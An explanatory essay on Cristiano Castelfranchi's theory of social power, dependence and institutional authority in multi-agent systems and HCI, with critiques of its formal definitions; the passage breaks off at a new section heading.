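# Cristiano Castelfranchi's theory of social power in multi-agent systems and human-computer interaction

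## What Castelfranchi said agent research had left out

Cristiano Castelfranchi's theory of social power explains how agents, human or artificial, come to have power over one another. It starts from what a single agent can and cannot do. An agent that cannot reach a goal alone needs another that can supply what is missing, and this need gives the other agent power over it. Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at the National Research Council in Rome, set out the idea in a 1990 paper, *Social Power: A Point Missed in Multi-Agent, DAI and HCI*. His account of power is part of a broader, goal-based theory of mind and society, which holds that people and machines act, gather knowledge and deal with one another in pursuit of goals, and that even emotions depend on them.

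The research fields in the paper's title share a vocabulary. An agent is a system, such as a person, robot or program, that has beliefs and goals and acts to reach its goals. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent wants to bring about, and a plan is a set of actions that lead to it. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment and so affect one another's goals. Research on such systems grew out of distributed artificial intelligence (DAI), a field whose community began in the early 1980s, according to the computer scientist Katia Sycara. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people work with machines.

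DAI dealt with problems too large or too scattered for one program. Durfee (1992), in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, a short survey for newcomers, gives the example of national air traffic. Each program has a small local view, and the programs must exchange enough information to form a complete picture. Programs also need a way to pass tasks to one another. In the Contract Net scheme, an agent with a task it cannot do announces it to the network, other agents bid for it, and the first agent picks the most suitable bidder. Agents are free not to bid, but Durfee observes that designers who use contracting generally assume that any agent that is able and not busy will be happy to take on the task.

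### The benevolence assumption

That expectation is the benevolence assumption, which holds that agents help whenever another agent asks and they are able. Jeffrey Rosenschein, on a Hebrew University page about early multi-agent research, traces the term "benevolent agents" to a 1985 paper he wrote with Michael Genesereth. They used it for the components of earlier DAI systems, whose designers had assumed that the components shared a common interest.

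Castelfranchi's group gave "benevolent" a different meaning. Mohamed and Huhns report in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm* that, for Rosenschein and Genesereth, benevolent agents have common goals, or at least goals that do not conflict. In *Strategic Social Planning* (1993), Miceli and Cesta, two of Castelfranchi's colleagues in Rome, call agent y benevolent towards agent x for a goal p if y will adopt p on coming to believe that x has it. If all agents have the same goals from the outset, nobody needs to ask why one helps another, but under the Rome definition researchers must ask in each case which agents adopt whose goals, which goals they adopt, and why.

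Designers had a practical motive for the assumption. A team with a problem to solve breaks it into parts and assigns them to agents whose goals the team has prescribed. *On being responsible* (David, Sichman and Coelho, 1999) calls this the top-down model of interaction. Castelfranchi and his colleague Rosaria Conte objected that researchers typically assume a collective goal before asking how to allocate tasks and coordinate actions. *Sociological Agents for Effective Social Action* (d'Inverno and Luck) takes up this criticism.

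Other theorists did try to explain cooperation, but they did it through what agents have in common in their minds. On the view that Miceli and Cesta describe as dominant in artificial intelligence, agents cooperate because their beliefs and intentions overlap to some degree. A related programme started from the rationality of the individual speaker: Cohen and Levesque (1988), in *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, derived the conditions for making a request from a formal account of intention and principles of rational action. Castelfranchi's group did not deny that people form joint intentions or make requests. Their complaint was that an overlap of intentions is itself something to explain, since agents with different goals have no obvious reason to arrive at one. Castelfranchi carried the quarrel into the study of conversation in a 1992 essay with the title *No More Cooperation,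 Please!*

### From limited powers to influence

Castelfranchi and his colleagues restated the argument of the 1990 paper several times in the following decade, and the steps below follow those restatements.

Castelfranchi's theory begins with agents that have their own goals and cannot reach all of them alone. David and colleagues credit the 1990 paper with the observation that such agents, however autonomous, necessarily depend on one another, because each can use the others' abilities and resources. These goals need not be selfish. In the panel discussion *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998), Castelfranchi insisted that a designer may give agents any motives, including altruism and concern for the group, without making them less rational. But he rejected models that take such motives for granted.

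An agent that needs help will not necessarily get it. Miceli and Cesta give an example set in a research centre, where the e-mail server is down and John wants to send a message. He does not know how to reset the server, but Carol does. Under the benevolence assumption, John asks and Carol helps. Without that assumption, John has to find out whether Carol is willing as well as able, and Miceli and Cesta describe three ways he could do this.

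John can exploit what Carol is going to do anyway. If she will soon need the e-mail herself, he only has to wait. He may even prefer to hide his need, to avoid owing her a favour or looking incompetent.

John can look for benevolence, but now he has a reason to expect it. Resetting the server may be part of Carol's job, he may have done her a favour in the past, or a general norm may apply, like the one that bus passengers give up their seats to disabled people. In this case he wants her to know that he needs her, and he may exaggerate his helplessness.

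Or he can look for something that Carol needs from him. She needs a translation that requires ancient Greek, which John knows and she does not. He can offer an exchange, provided Carol believes that she depends on him for the translation and that resetting the server is a way to get it. Since resetting a server does not in itself produce a translation, John has to create the connection by promising to translate if she helps or threatening not to if she refuses.

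Miceli and Cesta call this a problem-driven approach to social interaction. An agent turns to others because it has a problem it cannot solve, and it uses its knowledge of who can do what, and who needs what, to choose whom to approach. The same knowledge explains why the other agent complies. Dependence, which the theory defines formally as a relation between one agent's goal and another agent's ability, replaces the common goals of older designs as the reason agents interact.

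Power still matters when agents help freely, so a designer cannot remove it from a model by putting benevolence back in. If Carol resets the server out of kindness, a norm of reciprocation entitles her to expect something back, and John may have to show gratitude or acknowledge his subjection. According to Miceli and Cesta, an agent may prefer exchange because it wants to restore the balance it upset by asking for help.

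Miceli and Cesta offered the case of John and Carol as an illustration for CogAgent, a program that was to plan its requests for help in this way. The program was still in development, and they reported no results from running it. The example makes the argument clear and shows that its steps can be written as rules for a machine, but it cannot show that a machine with these rules does better than one without them.

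### Programs among programs, and users with machines

The argument applies most directly to programs that deal with each other, particularly when they work for different people. Conte (1999), in *Artificial social intelligence*, mentions BargainFinder, an early shopping agent that several CD stores blocked, possibly because its aims didn't benefit any particular store. BargainFinder needed the stores' cooperation and had nothing to offer in return. No rule for passing messages between programs would have solved that problem. Conte argues that agents in such settings are autonomous and not necessarily benevolent, and that a network of dependence, in which each agent needs some of the others, limits their autonomy.

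A user's personal assistant is different, because its designer means it to be benevolent and its willingness to help needs no explanation. The difficulties Conte lists are about how far its help should go: whether it may act on interests the user has not mentioned, and what grounds the user has for trusting it. Castelfranchi and Conte added that cooperation between people and computers, or between people through computers, depends largely on social roles, and that the parties seldom decide on it or negotiate it themselves. For HCI, then, the missing subject was how abilities, roles and discretion are distributed between a person and a system, more than the problem of an unwilling helper.

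### Social relations outside the mind

Beyond the dispute about benevolence, Castelfranchi and Conte (1992) argued in *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, under a heading of the same words, that "Society is out There, and not Only in the Mind". They were criticising the idealised reasoners of logic-based research, which they called hypercognitive agents. Such an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, knows its own mind completely and shares nearly all its knowledge with the others. Researchers who start from agents like these study a social relationship only to the extent that somebody has it in mind.

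Castelfranchi and Conte answer with a story about two vandals who go to an art gallery, independently of each other, to destroy the same picture. A guard stops the first, and while the guard is busy, the second tears the canvas. Both vandals get what they wanted, and each depended on the other's actions without knowing it. Now suppose that someone who owns other works by the same painter arranged for both vandals to be there, hoping to raise the value of those works. The plan exists only in the owner's mind, and the vandals need not know about the owner or each other. Castelfranchi and Conte find the same structure in many organisations, where whoever designed the roles had a common purpose in mind but the people who fill them may not.

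In the last version, nobody has the plan. Consumers buy goods that are useful to them and avoid inefficient ones, producers make what sells, and the quality of goods improves. Castelfranchi and Conte call this functional cooperation. Neither side intends the improvement, but it is not accidental, because it sustains the behaviour that produces it.

Castelfranchi and Conte count dependence and power among the bases of interaction that exist before agents have any beliefs about them. A modeller who records only agents' beliefs and intentions cannot represent an agent that needs another's help without knowing it, and so cannot predict what will change when the agent finds out.

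But the slogan claims more than the examples support. The vandals depend on each other only because each wants the picture destroyed, and that goal is in their minds. The relation between one agent's goal and another's ability is outside their minds, and it holds whether or not either of them has noticed it. Castelfranchi's later statements fit this narrower reading. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi (1997) founds all social life on the action and mind of individuals and holds that important forms of cooperation do require beliefs and intentions. He criticises the picture of a group as a single shared mind. He also says that cognition, communication and agreement are not enough to model cooperation, because structures of dependence emerge without anyone's awareness and then affect what the participants think and do.

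### Had anyone really missed the point?

Durfee reports that some researchers called common goals contrived, and others replied that the agents are artificial anyway, so designers can simply build the goals in. That reply is fair when one team builds every agent, and Castelfranchi's argument gives such a team little reason to change its design. But the reply fails when the agents belong to rival owners, as with BargainFinder and the CD stores. Durfee adds that even teammates with a common goal may disagree. For example, specialists in marketing, design and manufacture may all want a good and profitable car but disagree about how to make one.

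A harder objection comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. If Castelfranchi's point was only that agents may not want to help, researchers had already addressed it. Rosenschein and Genesereth named the benevolence assumption in order to do without it, and their paper on deals among self-interested agents came out five years before Castelfranchi's. By 1992 Durfee could cite work on deals between adversaries, on agents that lie, and on cooperation among selfish agents that expect to meet again.

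The reply is that game theory leaves out an earlier step. Its models take as given each agent's payoff in each possible outcome. For John and Carol, a game theorist would make a table of what each of them gains if both help, if only one does, and if neither does. The table can show that a bargain is worth making. But the payoffs could be the same whether John is unable to reset the server, lacks permission, or merely finds the job tedious. A theory of dependence records which of these is true and how Carol came to be the person he has to deal with, neither of which is in the table.

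Castelfranchi made a similar point in a panel discussion at a 1997 workshop. Utility, he said, is an abstract device for choosing among motives, not itself a motive. An agent that only maximises utility puts its resources wherever they yield the most, whatever the goal. An agent with real goals wants particular results and looks for the means to achieve them, which other agents may have. The game theorist Ken Binmore, on the same panel, rejected the idea that society has properties that a theory of individuals cannot explain. He held that one cannot even define an equilibrium (a state in which no one gains by changing course alone) without a theory of individual action, and that a workable society has to accept that people respond to incentives. Castelfranchi could agree with much of this, since he too begins with the individual. They differ over whether explanation starts with incentives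 or whether incentives themselves need explaining.

A game theorist could work out the payoffs from the agents' goals and abilities, and the two approaches overlap in John's offer to Carol, which Miceli and Cesta describe as a form of negotiation based on assumed dependence. The offer also raises a problem for the theory of dependence. Neither John nor Carol can tell whether the exchange is a good one unless they can compare their needs, and also compare the effort involved in a translation and a server reset. Miceli and Cesta admit that these quantities need more careful study. Utility would provide a common measure, but Castelfranchi cannot simply adopt it, because he holds that an agent's goals are not interchangeable.

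## Personal power, dependence and power over others

John could bargain with Carol because each had an ability that the other lacked and both of them knew it. In *Using Social Power to Enable Agents to Reason*, Carabelea, Boissier and Castelfranchi (2005) defined such conditions in logic so that a program could work out who has power over whom. The definitions build on one another, starting with a single agent.

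### What one agent can do

An agent can perform an action if it knows how and has all the resources the action needs. It can achieve a goal if it can supply every part of some plan that leads to the goal. In the paper's example, agent A owns a printer and knows how to use it, so A can print.

An agent that is able to act may still lack permission. An agent is entitled to an action if it has permission to perform it and to use the necessary resources. It is entitled to a goal if it is permitted to pursue the goal and to carry out every part of some plan to achieve it. An agent that is both able and entitled to do something has the "power-of" doing it.

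For goals, this definition has a gap, because an agent may have the ability to carry out one plan and permission to carry out another. Suppose A is allowed to use the library's printer but does not know how, and knows how to use the director's printer but is not allowed to. The definition gives A the power to print, although A has no way of printing that is both feasible and allowed. The definition should require a single plan that A is both able and permitted to carry out.

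An agent with the power-of printing has the full power only if it also has access to that power, which means that it believes it has the power and can commit itself to using it. These agents act on intentions, and an agent will not form an intention to do something it thinks it cannot do. If an administrator gives A the right to print but forgets to tell A, A will keep looking for someone else to print its documents. Another agent may know about A's power when A does not, and if it wants A to print something, it should first tell A about the power. An agent that knows it has a power but cannot decide for itself when to use it still has no access to it.

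### From B's need to A's influence

If agent B wants to print a document but does not know how, and agent A can supply what B lacks, then B depends on A for this goal. B would also depend on A if B were able to print but needed A's permission. Earlier versions of the theory covered only missing abilities and resources, and Carabelea and colleagues added permission.

Dependence is objective, so B can depend on A without knowing it. But on this definition, A has power over B only when B believes that it depends on A.

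B has a power of its own, to negotiate in electronic markets. Because B believes that it needs A for one of its goals, A has the power to influence how B uses this power, although negotiating has nothing to do with printing. A asks B to negotiate on its behalf whenever A wants, and B agrees, which gives A an indirect power to negotiate. B keeps the ability and the permission to negotiate but loses access to them, because A now decides when to use them.

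The example shows how a need in one area can lead to control in another, but under the formulas A gains far more than an agent would normally get for one print job. B's need for a single document gives A influence over everything B can do, however burdensome it is for B. The transfer has no time limit, so B can no longer decide to negotiate for itself. No rule obliges A to print the document.

B complies only because of the last formula, under which B grants any request from A if A has the power of influencing B. Carabelea and colleagues admit that autonomous agents can refuse, but say that they set this aside. This is a large simplification, because a designer who used the rule as written would bring back much of the automatic helpfulness that Castelfranchi had objected to. A more realistic rule would let B weigh the document against what the request requires of it, and would tie B's help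 to A's printing.

### Testing the definition of dependence

Under the formula for missing abilities, B depends on A for a goal if every plan that achieves the goal includes something that B cannot do and A can. Under the formula for missing permission, if B is not entitled to the goal, then A can grant B the permission. Both formulas give wrong results in cases they should not cover.

If no plan achieves the goal, then any statement about "every plan" is true, because there is no plan to make it false. An agent that wants to build a perpetual-motion machine therefore depends on every agent in the system, itself included. The permission formula fails in a similar way. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so an agent that already has permission depends on everyone for it. Both faults are easy to repair:

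| Missing | Formula as printed | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | ∀p [achieves(p, g) ⇒ ∃s in p: ¬can_do(B, s) ∧ can_do(A, s)] | ∃p achieves(p, g), and the printed condition |
| Permission | ¬entitled_to(B, g) ⇒ can_empower(A, B, g) | ¬entitled_to(B, g) ∧ can_empower(A, B, g) |

Here p is a plan, s a part of it and g the goal. d'Inverno and Luck (1996) had already made the first repair in *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks*, where they required a non-empty set of plans when restating an earlier version of the theory. Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid the problem by putting goals for which an agent has no plan in a separate category.

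If a second agent, C, arrives with a printer, B depends on both A and C under the formula, since either can do the step that B cannot. But each now has less power over B, which can go to C if A asks too much. Carabelea and colleagues describe A as the only agent able to print, but their formula does not require this.

Now suppose there is no second printer, but agent D can copy the document by hand, which would suit B just as well. One plan needs A and the other needs D. Neither A nor D is needed in every plan, so B depends on nobody, although it cannot reach its goal alone. It should make no difference to B whether the alternative helper belongs to the same plan or a different one.

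d'Inverno and Luck proposed to separate agents that could help from agents that are really needed, and to speak of real dependence only where every plan needs the other agent. This is a useful distinction, but their formula still counts both printer owners as needed, because it tests whether A can do the missing step and not whether someone else can. A better test would be to remove A and see whether B still has a workable plan. With either C or D present, it does.

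B may also have a slow printer of its own. It can then print without help, so it does not depend on A, but it would still gain from using A's faster machine and might pay for it. In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) distinguish strong dependence, where one agent needs another, from weak dependence, where, as here, it is merely better off relying on the other. They express the agent's beliefs as probabilities.

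### When the belief is false

Suppose that A's printer broke yesterday and B has not heard. B believes that it depends on A, but it does not, because A can no longer print. By definition, A still has power over B. This seems right as a description of bluffing, since A can get B to negotiate for as long as the mistake lasts. If B instead objectively depends on A without knowing it, A can frustrate B's goal by leaving B's document unprinted. But A cannot use the need to get anything from B, because that requires B to believe that it depends on A.

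Castelfranchi's collaborators have not always made this distinction. Sichman and Demazeau describe power over another agent as objective too, so that it exists as soon as the dependence does. The choice of term matters little as long as a model keeps the two relations separate.

The formula for influence includes only B's beliefs, but A's beliefs matter too. In the printer example, both agents know that B needs A. If A had not noticed this, it would have no reason to make a request. An agent lacks full power over a printer if it does not know it may use it, and by the same reasoning A should not have the full power of influencing B until A knows that B needs it.

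### Dependence between several agents

Two agents can depend on each other, and one agent can depend on several. The theory has names for four such patterns:

| Type | Who needs whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | Two agents need each other for different goals | B needs A to print a letter, and A needs B to negotiate a purchase |
| Mutual | Two agents need each other for the same goal | A and B both want a report in print, which only B can write and only A can print |
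| OR-dependence | An agent needs any one of several others | B needs a printer, and both A and C have one |
| AND-dependence | An agent needs several others together | B wants a bound book, which only A can print and only D can bind |

Mutual dependence, in which agents need each other for the same goal, leads to cooperation, while reciprocal dependence leads to exchange. Exchange is riskier because one agent has to help first and trust the other to return the favour. Agents with the same goal do not face this risk, since neither gains by dropping out. When an agent needs only one of several possible helpers (OR-dependence), the helpers weaken one another's position, but when it needs all of them (AND-dependence), each can block the whole plan.

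### An older theory of power and need

The idea that power comes from another's need predates 1990. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. In his account, dependence increases with how much someone wants what the other party controls, and decreases with how easily they can get it elsewhere. He defined power as the amount of resistance one party could overcome in the other. The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley had given dependence a similar role in 1959, and exchange theory, which treats social relations as a trade in rewards, uses the same idea.

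In Emerson's example, two children have only each other to play with, and they take turns deciding what to do. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with one of them. The balance shifts, and Emerson predicts that the child who now has two playmates will slowly come to dominate the other. Neither child has to understand what is happening. The weaker child can restore the balance by losing interest in play, finding new friends, giving the stronger child more reason to value the friendship, or joining forces with the newcomer so that the stronger child no longer has a separate playmate.

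This theory easily accounts for the second printer owner, C, because dependence comes in degrees. C gives B an alternative and so reduces A's power. Emerson also allows power to extend from one area to another. For example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may let that person draw them into crime. But the strength of the dependence limits how much resistance the other person can overcome, and the printer formulas contain no such limit.

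Castelfranchi's theory starts from an agent's personal skills and possessions. Emerson left these out of his own theory because their relevance varies from one relation to the next, and he thought it a mistake to treat power as an attribute of a person. Starting from them lets Castelfranchi explain why one agent needs another. Where Emerson would say that B wants a printed document and has few ways to get one, Castelfranchi would specify whether B lacks a printer, the knowledge to use it, or permission, since each problem has a different remedy. Castelfranchi's analysis also includes belief as a separate factor, which Emerson's equation does not.

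The drawback is that Castelfranchi's definitions include no measure of dependence. Sichman and Demazeau left this for future work. They suggested counting the actions and resources a plan requires and the agents able to supply what is missing, then weighting the result by the importance of the goal. This would reintroduce both of Emerson's variables.

### Dependence networks in a program

In 1994 Jaime Simão Sichman, Yves Demazeau, Conte and Castelfranchi published a way for programs to calculate their own dependences. Each agent keeps an entry for every agent it knows about, including itself, listing that agent's goals, actions, resources and plans. To see whether it needs help with a goal, it checks its plans for actions it cannot perform and looks up who can. The result is a dependence network that links each goal to its plans, each plan to the missing actions, and each missing action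 to the possible helpers. If nobody can help, the helper is marked "unknown".

The agent then considers whether a possible helper also needs something from it. It checks this first against its own plans, and then against the plans it believes the helper has, to see whether the helper would reach the same conclusion. The best partner has the same goal and would recognise the mutual dependence, while the worst can help but needs nothing in return.

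When d'Inverno and Luck rewrote the 1994 definitions in a formal specification language, they found several faults. An agent that needed help with one action could count as depending on another agent for a different action that it could perform itself. On one reading, reciprocal dependence required a single agent to have both goals, which would rule out ordinary bargains in which each side has only one of them. The model also assumed that any two agents had identical information about each other. In Sichman and Demazeau's later version, an agent depends on another only for an action it cannot perform itself, each side needs to have only its own goal, and agents can discover and correct mistakes about one another.

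Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, tested the mechanism on an imaginary research laboratory with five agents. The agent at the centre of the runs had three goals, which Sichman weighted by importance:

- a paper on multi-agent systems and social simulation (30)
- a paper on multi-agent systems alone (20)
- a review of someone else's paper (10)

It could write the review unaided. Both papers required LaTeX, a typesetting system it could not use, and the most important paper also required a section on social simulation that it could not write.

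When the agent was alone in the system, it chose the review. Then two colleagues who knew LaTeX arrived, which made the paper worth 20 possible, and the agent asked each of them for help. Both refused because it had nothing to offer them, so it went back to the review. A third newcomer also knew LaTeX. It wanted to produce a paper on multi-agent systems but had no plan for one, so it agreed to help.

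The paper worth 30 was impossible in all these runs because nobody present could write the section on social simulation. The formula of Carabelea and colleagues would still have counted the agent as dependent on all three LaTeX users for this paper, although their help would not have been enough. Sichman's program avoids this mistake because it checks that each missing action can be supplied by someone before it treats a goal as achievable.

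These runs show that agents can calculate dependences, change their choices as others come and go, and refuse. But the outcomes follow directly from the rules, Sichman limited partnerships to two agents, and a person typed in whatever the agents were supposed to have perceived or inferred. Sichman did not compare the agents with others that chose their partners differently, so the runs don't measure how much the mechanism helps. Sichman and Demazeau argue that it needs fewer messages than the Contract Net, because their agents introduce themselves once and then approach only likely helpers.

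The mechanism can also correct an agent's false belief that it depends on another. In an example from Sichman and Demazeau, a researcher asks a newcomer for help, mistakenly believing that the newcomer knows LaTeX. The newcomer sees that the request does not fit its own calculation and says that it cannot help, and the researcher corrects its entry for the newcomer. This works because the designers made all their agents sincere. An agent that wanted to keep its influence would have no reason to admit that its printer was broken.

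### Groups and games

Later researchers studied dependence in groups and the stability of joint plans. Brainov and Sandholm (1999), in *Power, Dependence and Stability in Multiagent Plans*, extended dependence networks to include an agent that depends on a whole group and a group that depends on one agent. They used decision theory, the study of rational choice between options, and assumed that agents are self-interested. They defined dependence through relations between the agents' plans and gave the exact conditions under which a joint plan is stable. This adds the choice that is missing when agents grant every request. Boella, Sauro and Van der Torre (2004), in *Power and dependence relations in groups of agents*, stayed closer to Castelfranchi. They derived power and dependence from the goals and skills of individual agents, and treated organisations as structures that emerge from these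 relations.

The most thorough reworking comes from game theory. In *Dependence in games and dependence games*, Grossi and Turrini (2011) argue that researchers were wrong to see game theory and dependence theory as rivals. They observe that dependence theory existed in several versions and that its early promise of a calculus for predicting behaviour had led mainly to simulations. In their definition, one player depends on another for an outcome if the other's choice in that outcome is the best one for the first player.

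The prisoner's dilemma illustrates dependence between agents. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The players depend on each other when both cooperate, because each is doing what is best for the other. Neither depends on the other if both defect, since each is then doing what is best for itself.

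In *Dependence Theory via Game Theory*, Grossi and Turrini prove that such an exchange of favours is reciprocal exactly when its outcome would be an equilibrium if the players exchanged control of their moves in some way but kept their own preferences. They illustrate this with a story in which a stranger offers two horsemen $100 for the owner of the slower horse. Neither rider moves, because each wants to lose. Another passer-by suggests that they swap horses, and each then rides the other's horse as fast as he can so that his own will come second. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who controls the other's move will make the other cooperate, so after a swap both cooperate. Grossi and Turrini also identify which agreements are stable, meaning that no group of players could make another agreement that they all preferred. Two agreements are possible in the prisoner's dilemma, and only the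 one to cooperate is stable.

The definition oddly implies that I depend on a player whose choice makes no difference to me, because all that player's choices are equally good for me. Requiring a real gain would exclude this case. The game version differs more deeply from Castelfranchi's theory in that it can identify a bargain that will hold but, like the payoff table for John and Carol, it leaves out abilities, permissions and beliefs.

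De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, uses games to quantify influence. In his model, a player's choices can reflect another player's preferences as well as its own, and the weight given to the other player's preferences measures that player's actual power. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection remains an equilibrium as long as neither player gives the other's preferences more than one-sixth of the weight.

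## How groups and institutions create power

A police officer can stop a driver who needs nothing from the officer and could easily get away, so dependence between the two does not explain why the driver pulls over. Castelfranchi took up this kind of power in "The Micro-Macro Constitution of Power", an essay in ProtoSociology's 2003 collection on the philosophy of social life, *Understanding the Social II*. Carabelea and colleagues built on the essay in their formal theory. They adopted its idea that power is not originally social, because even an agent on its own can do some things and not others. They also used its example of a woman who surrenders to a policeman, which they take as surrender to the institution he represents, not to him.

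Castelfranchi's theory starts from individuals, but it also accounts for the power of institutions. In *The cognitive and behavioral mediation of institutions*, Tummolini and Castelfranchi (2006) argue that an institution has effects only through what many people believe and do. On this account, an arrest is a collective action, although those involved treat it as the act of one officer. The officer's words have consequences because a colleague drives the suspect to the station, a jailer locks the cell and a judge accepts the report. Tummolini and Castelfranchi call the officer's power "artificial" and say that a group confers it through a sort of collective permission. A role is a device for assigning such powers to whoever fills it.

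The colleague, the jailer and the judge use their own abilities, but together they give the officer a power that none of them would have alone. They could take it away by no longer treating the officer's words as an arrest. A man in a stolen uniform may still get a suspect to surrender, just as A could exploit B's belief in a printer that no longer worked. But the jailer will not lock the cell for him after finding out who he is.

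### Authority, norms, contracts and commitments

Carabelea and colleagues describe a group by its roles, the authority of some roles over others, and the norms that apply to each role. They then add contracts and commitments, which gives four sources of power over an agent X besides X's own needs:

| Source | Who has power over X | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Another agent, Y | Y's role has authority over X's role |
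| Norm | The group | The group has a norm for X's role |
| Contract | Another agent, Y | X has signed a contract with Y |
| Commitment | Another agent, Y | X has committed itself to Y |

In each case, the power over X concerns a particular power that X has. In their example of a soccer team, a player has the power to play a move, such as passing or running to a position, and the power to play the ball with the left foot, the right foot or both. The team gives the coach authority over the first power but not the second, so the coach can decide that a player should pass, but the player decides which foot to use.

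Written to fit this example, the authority rule is:

power_over(Y, X, p) if Y plays R1, X plays R2, and authority_over(R1, R2, p)

Here R1 is the coach's role, R2 is the player's role, and p is the power to play a move. The printed formula swaps the two agents, which would give players power over their coach.

The next step in the argument also has a gap. Carabelea and colleagues say that if both agents know their roles, the coach has the power of influencing the player, and they refer to their earlier formula for influence. But that formula requires the player to have a goal for which the coach has power over him, and passing the ball may not be one of his goals. One solution is to add a goal, such as staying in the team, for which the player needs the coach. Authority would then be a form of dependence. The other is to let the player's acceptance of the coach's authority replace need as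 the basis for influence. A player in his last match before retirement, who has nothing to gain or lose from the coach, may still do as he is told. Only the second solution covers this case, which suggests that authority is a separate source of power.

Norms give power to the group as a whole. If the team requires all players to wear the same equipment, the team decides what each player wears. A group often appoints someone to act for it, but Carabelea and colleagues insist that the real power stays with the group, and they cite the policeman as an example. A player who refuses to give the team this power still decides what to wear. Their formulas do not ensure compliance, so the group also needs penalties or some other means of enforcement.

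Carabelea and colleagues regard a contract as a special case of a norm, because it binds the parties only in a group whose norms require members to honour contracts. Their formulas do not quite match this view, since a norm gives power to the group and a contract gives it to the other party. Deriving contracts from norms would require a further rule by which the group lends its power to the party that the contract favours.

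Commitments are weaker than contracts, and Carabelea and colleagues leave open whether a commitment gives any power if no norm enforces it. Without such a norm, nothing makes X keep its word if it promises to negotiate for Y and then changes its mind. In *A Framework for Norm-Based Inter-Agent Dependence*, López y López, Luck and d'Inverno avoid the question by defining social commitments as a kind of norm. In their model, obligations generally come with membership of a society, last as long as the agent stays, and carry punishments. Agents create social commitments by agreement, and these end when the agent has done what it promised and can claim a reward.

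The reward may answer the open question. If X wants something that only Y can give, Y has power over X even if they are strangers and no group will enforce X's promise. But this power again comes from X's dependence on Y, and the promise only specifies what X has to do. With neither a reward nor a group to enforce the promise, Y has to rely on X's habit of keeping promises.

Agents negotiate their commitments, so the power they already have affects the terms. The owner of the only printer, for example, can demand favorable ones. If the group then enforces all contracts, it enforces this unequal contract as firmly as a fair one.

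### Deciding whether to join

An agent outside a group is still constrained by its dependence on some other agents. If it joins, it also becomes subject to the group's norms and the authority of its superiors. Carabelea and colleagues want agents to be able to work out in advance whether joining is worth it.

Some of the gains are direct. The group may pay the agent for filling a role or let it use a printer. The agent may also receive authority over others. In their example, agent A takes orders from B but gives orders to C, and A also has a contract with B. Although B is A's superior, B must honour the contract or face the consequences, so A also has power over B.

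Carabelea and colleagues consider security the main reason for an agent to join a group, because the norms that stop it from cheating also stop the other members. Their claim that no member will be able to cheat is too strong, since they also accept that members can disobey and take the punishment. A norm can still be valuable if members sometimes break it.

The exchange between Carol and John can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose Carol values the translation at 10 and the effort of resetting the server at 4. If she has to act first and thinks there is an even chance that John will keep his promise, her expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. In a group whose norms raise that chance to nine in ten, it is 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The constraint on John is therefore worth 4 to her per exchange, and she should accept constraints on herself if she loses less than that by them. John benefits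 too, because his promise can now get him help that Carol might otherwise refuse.

An agent can use the formulas to work out which powers it would lose and gain, but not how much each one is worth, so it needs further information to compare the gains with the losses. Carabelea and colleagues had started to program the reasoning in Prolog, a logic programming language, and planned to test it in an application. They also point out that a group that intends to assign goals to a role should admit only agents with the power to achieve those goals.

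Castelfranchi and Falcone describe the same trade-off in terms of autonomy in *Founding Autonomy* (2004). They treat an agent as autonomous from someone and for something, such as a goal or a resource it needs. Its autonomy depends on internal resources, such as skills and knowledge, and on external ones, which other agents and norms can provide or limit. Acting in an organisation therefore reduces an agent's autonomy in some respects and may increase it in others. For example, an employee who gets access to the office printer no longer needs the print shop, but a manager now sets her hours.

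It is unclear whether her autonomy has increased overall. If the firm can withdraw the permission, she now depends on her employer instead of the print shop, and she may also depend on that employer for her salary. She gains more lasting autonomy if the firm teaches her a skill, because she keeps it when she leaves.

The kind of autonomy an agent gives up also matters. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) distinguished executive autonomy (how an agent carries out a task) from motivational autonomy (which goals it pursues). The soccer player who chooses which foot to use keeps some executive autonomy, even though the coach chooses the move.

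### Transfer, accumulation and inequality

If agents can gain powers through other agents, some may end up with far more than others. In *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions*, Castelfranchi (2015) maintains that the spontaneous trend is necessarily towards inequality. He discusses how one power turns into another, how agents transfer and accumulate powers, and how power changes from a means into an end. He also writes about power "capital" and the "alienation" of power.

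Castelfranchi states the trend towards inequality in his summary of the paper without arguing for it, but the 2005 formulas suggest how it could come about. If A already controls B's power to negotiate, as in the printer example, and agent C needs a negotiator, C has to go to A. A can ask for one of C's powers in return, and each new power gives A something to offer to more agents. The word "alienation" fits B's position because B still has a skill that it no longer controls.

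The same mechanism helps explain why an agent might want power for its own sake. An agent that does not know its future goals has a reason to collect powers that would serve many goals, much as people save money before they know what they will buy. A natural way to understand "capital" is as power accumulated for this reason.

But the mechanism does not make inequality inevitable, because it relies on the rule that agents grant every request from someone who has influence over them. If C can refuse, or find another negotiator, A's advantage may stop growing. The weaker side can also restore the balance in the ways Emerson described, which can arise as spontaneously as the accumulation does. To establish the trend, Castelfranchi would have to show that power usually accumulates faster than the weaker side can restore the balance.

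Castelfranchi counts spontaneous subjection and leadership based on values among the forms of influence. The 2005 formulas don't cover spontaneous subjection, because in them an agent hands over a power only after a request. Yet a driver may slow down at the sight of a parked police car whose officer is asleep. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this the officer's power. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) argues that agents can have structural power, against the intuition that their power works only through what they intentionally do. A simpler description of the police example is that the driver responds to the institution and the officer need not do anything.

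### Can ability and dependence explain a wedding?

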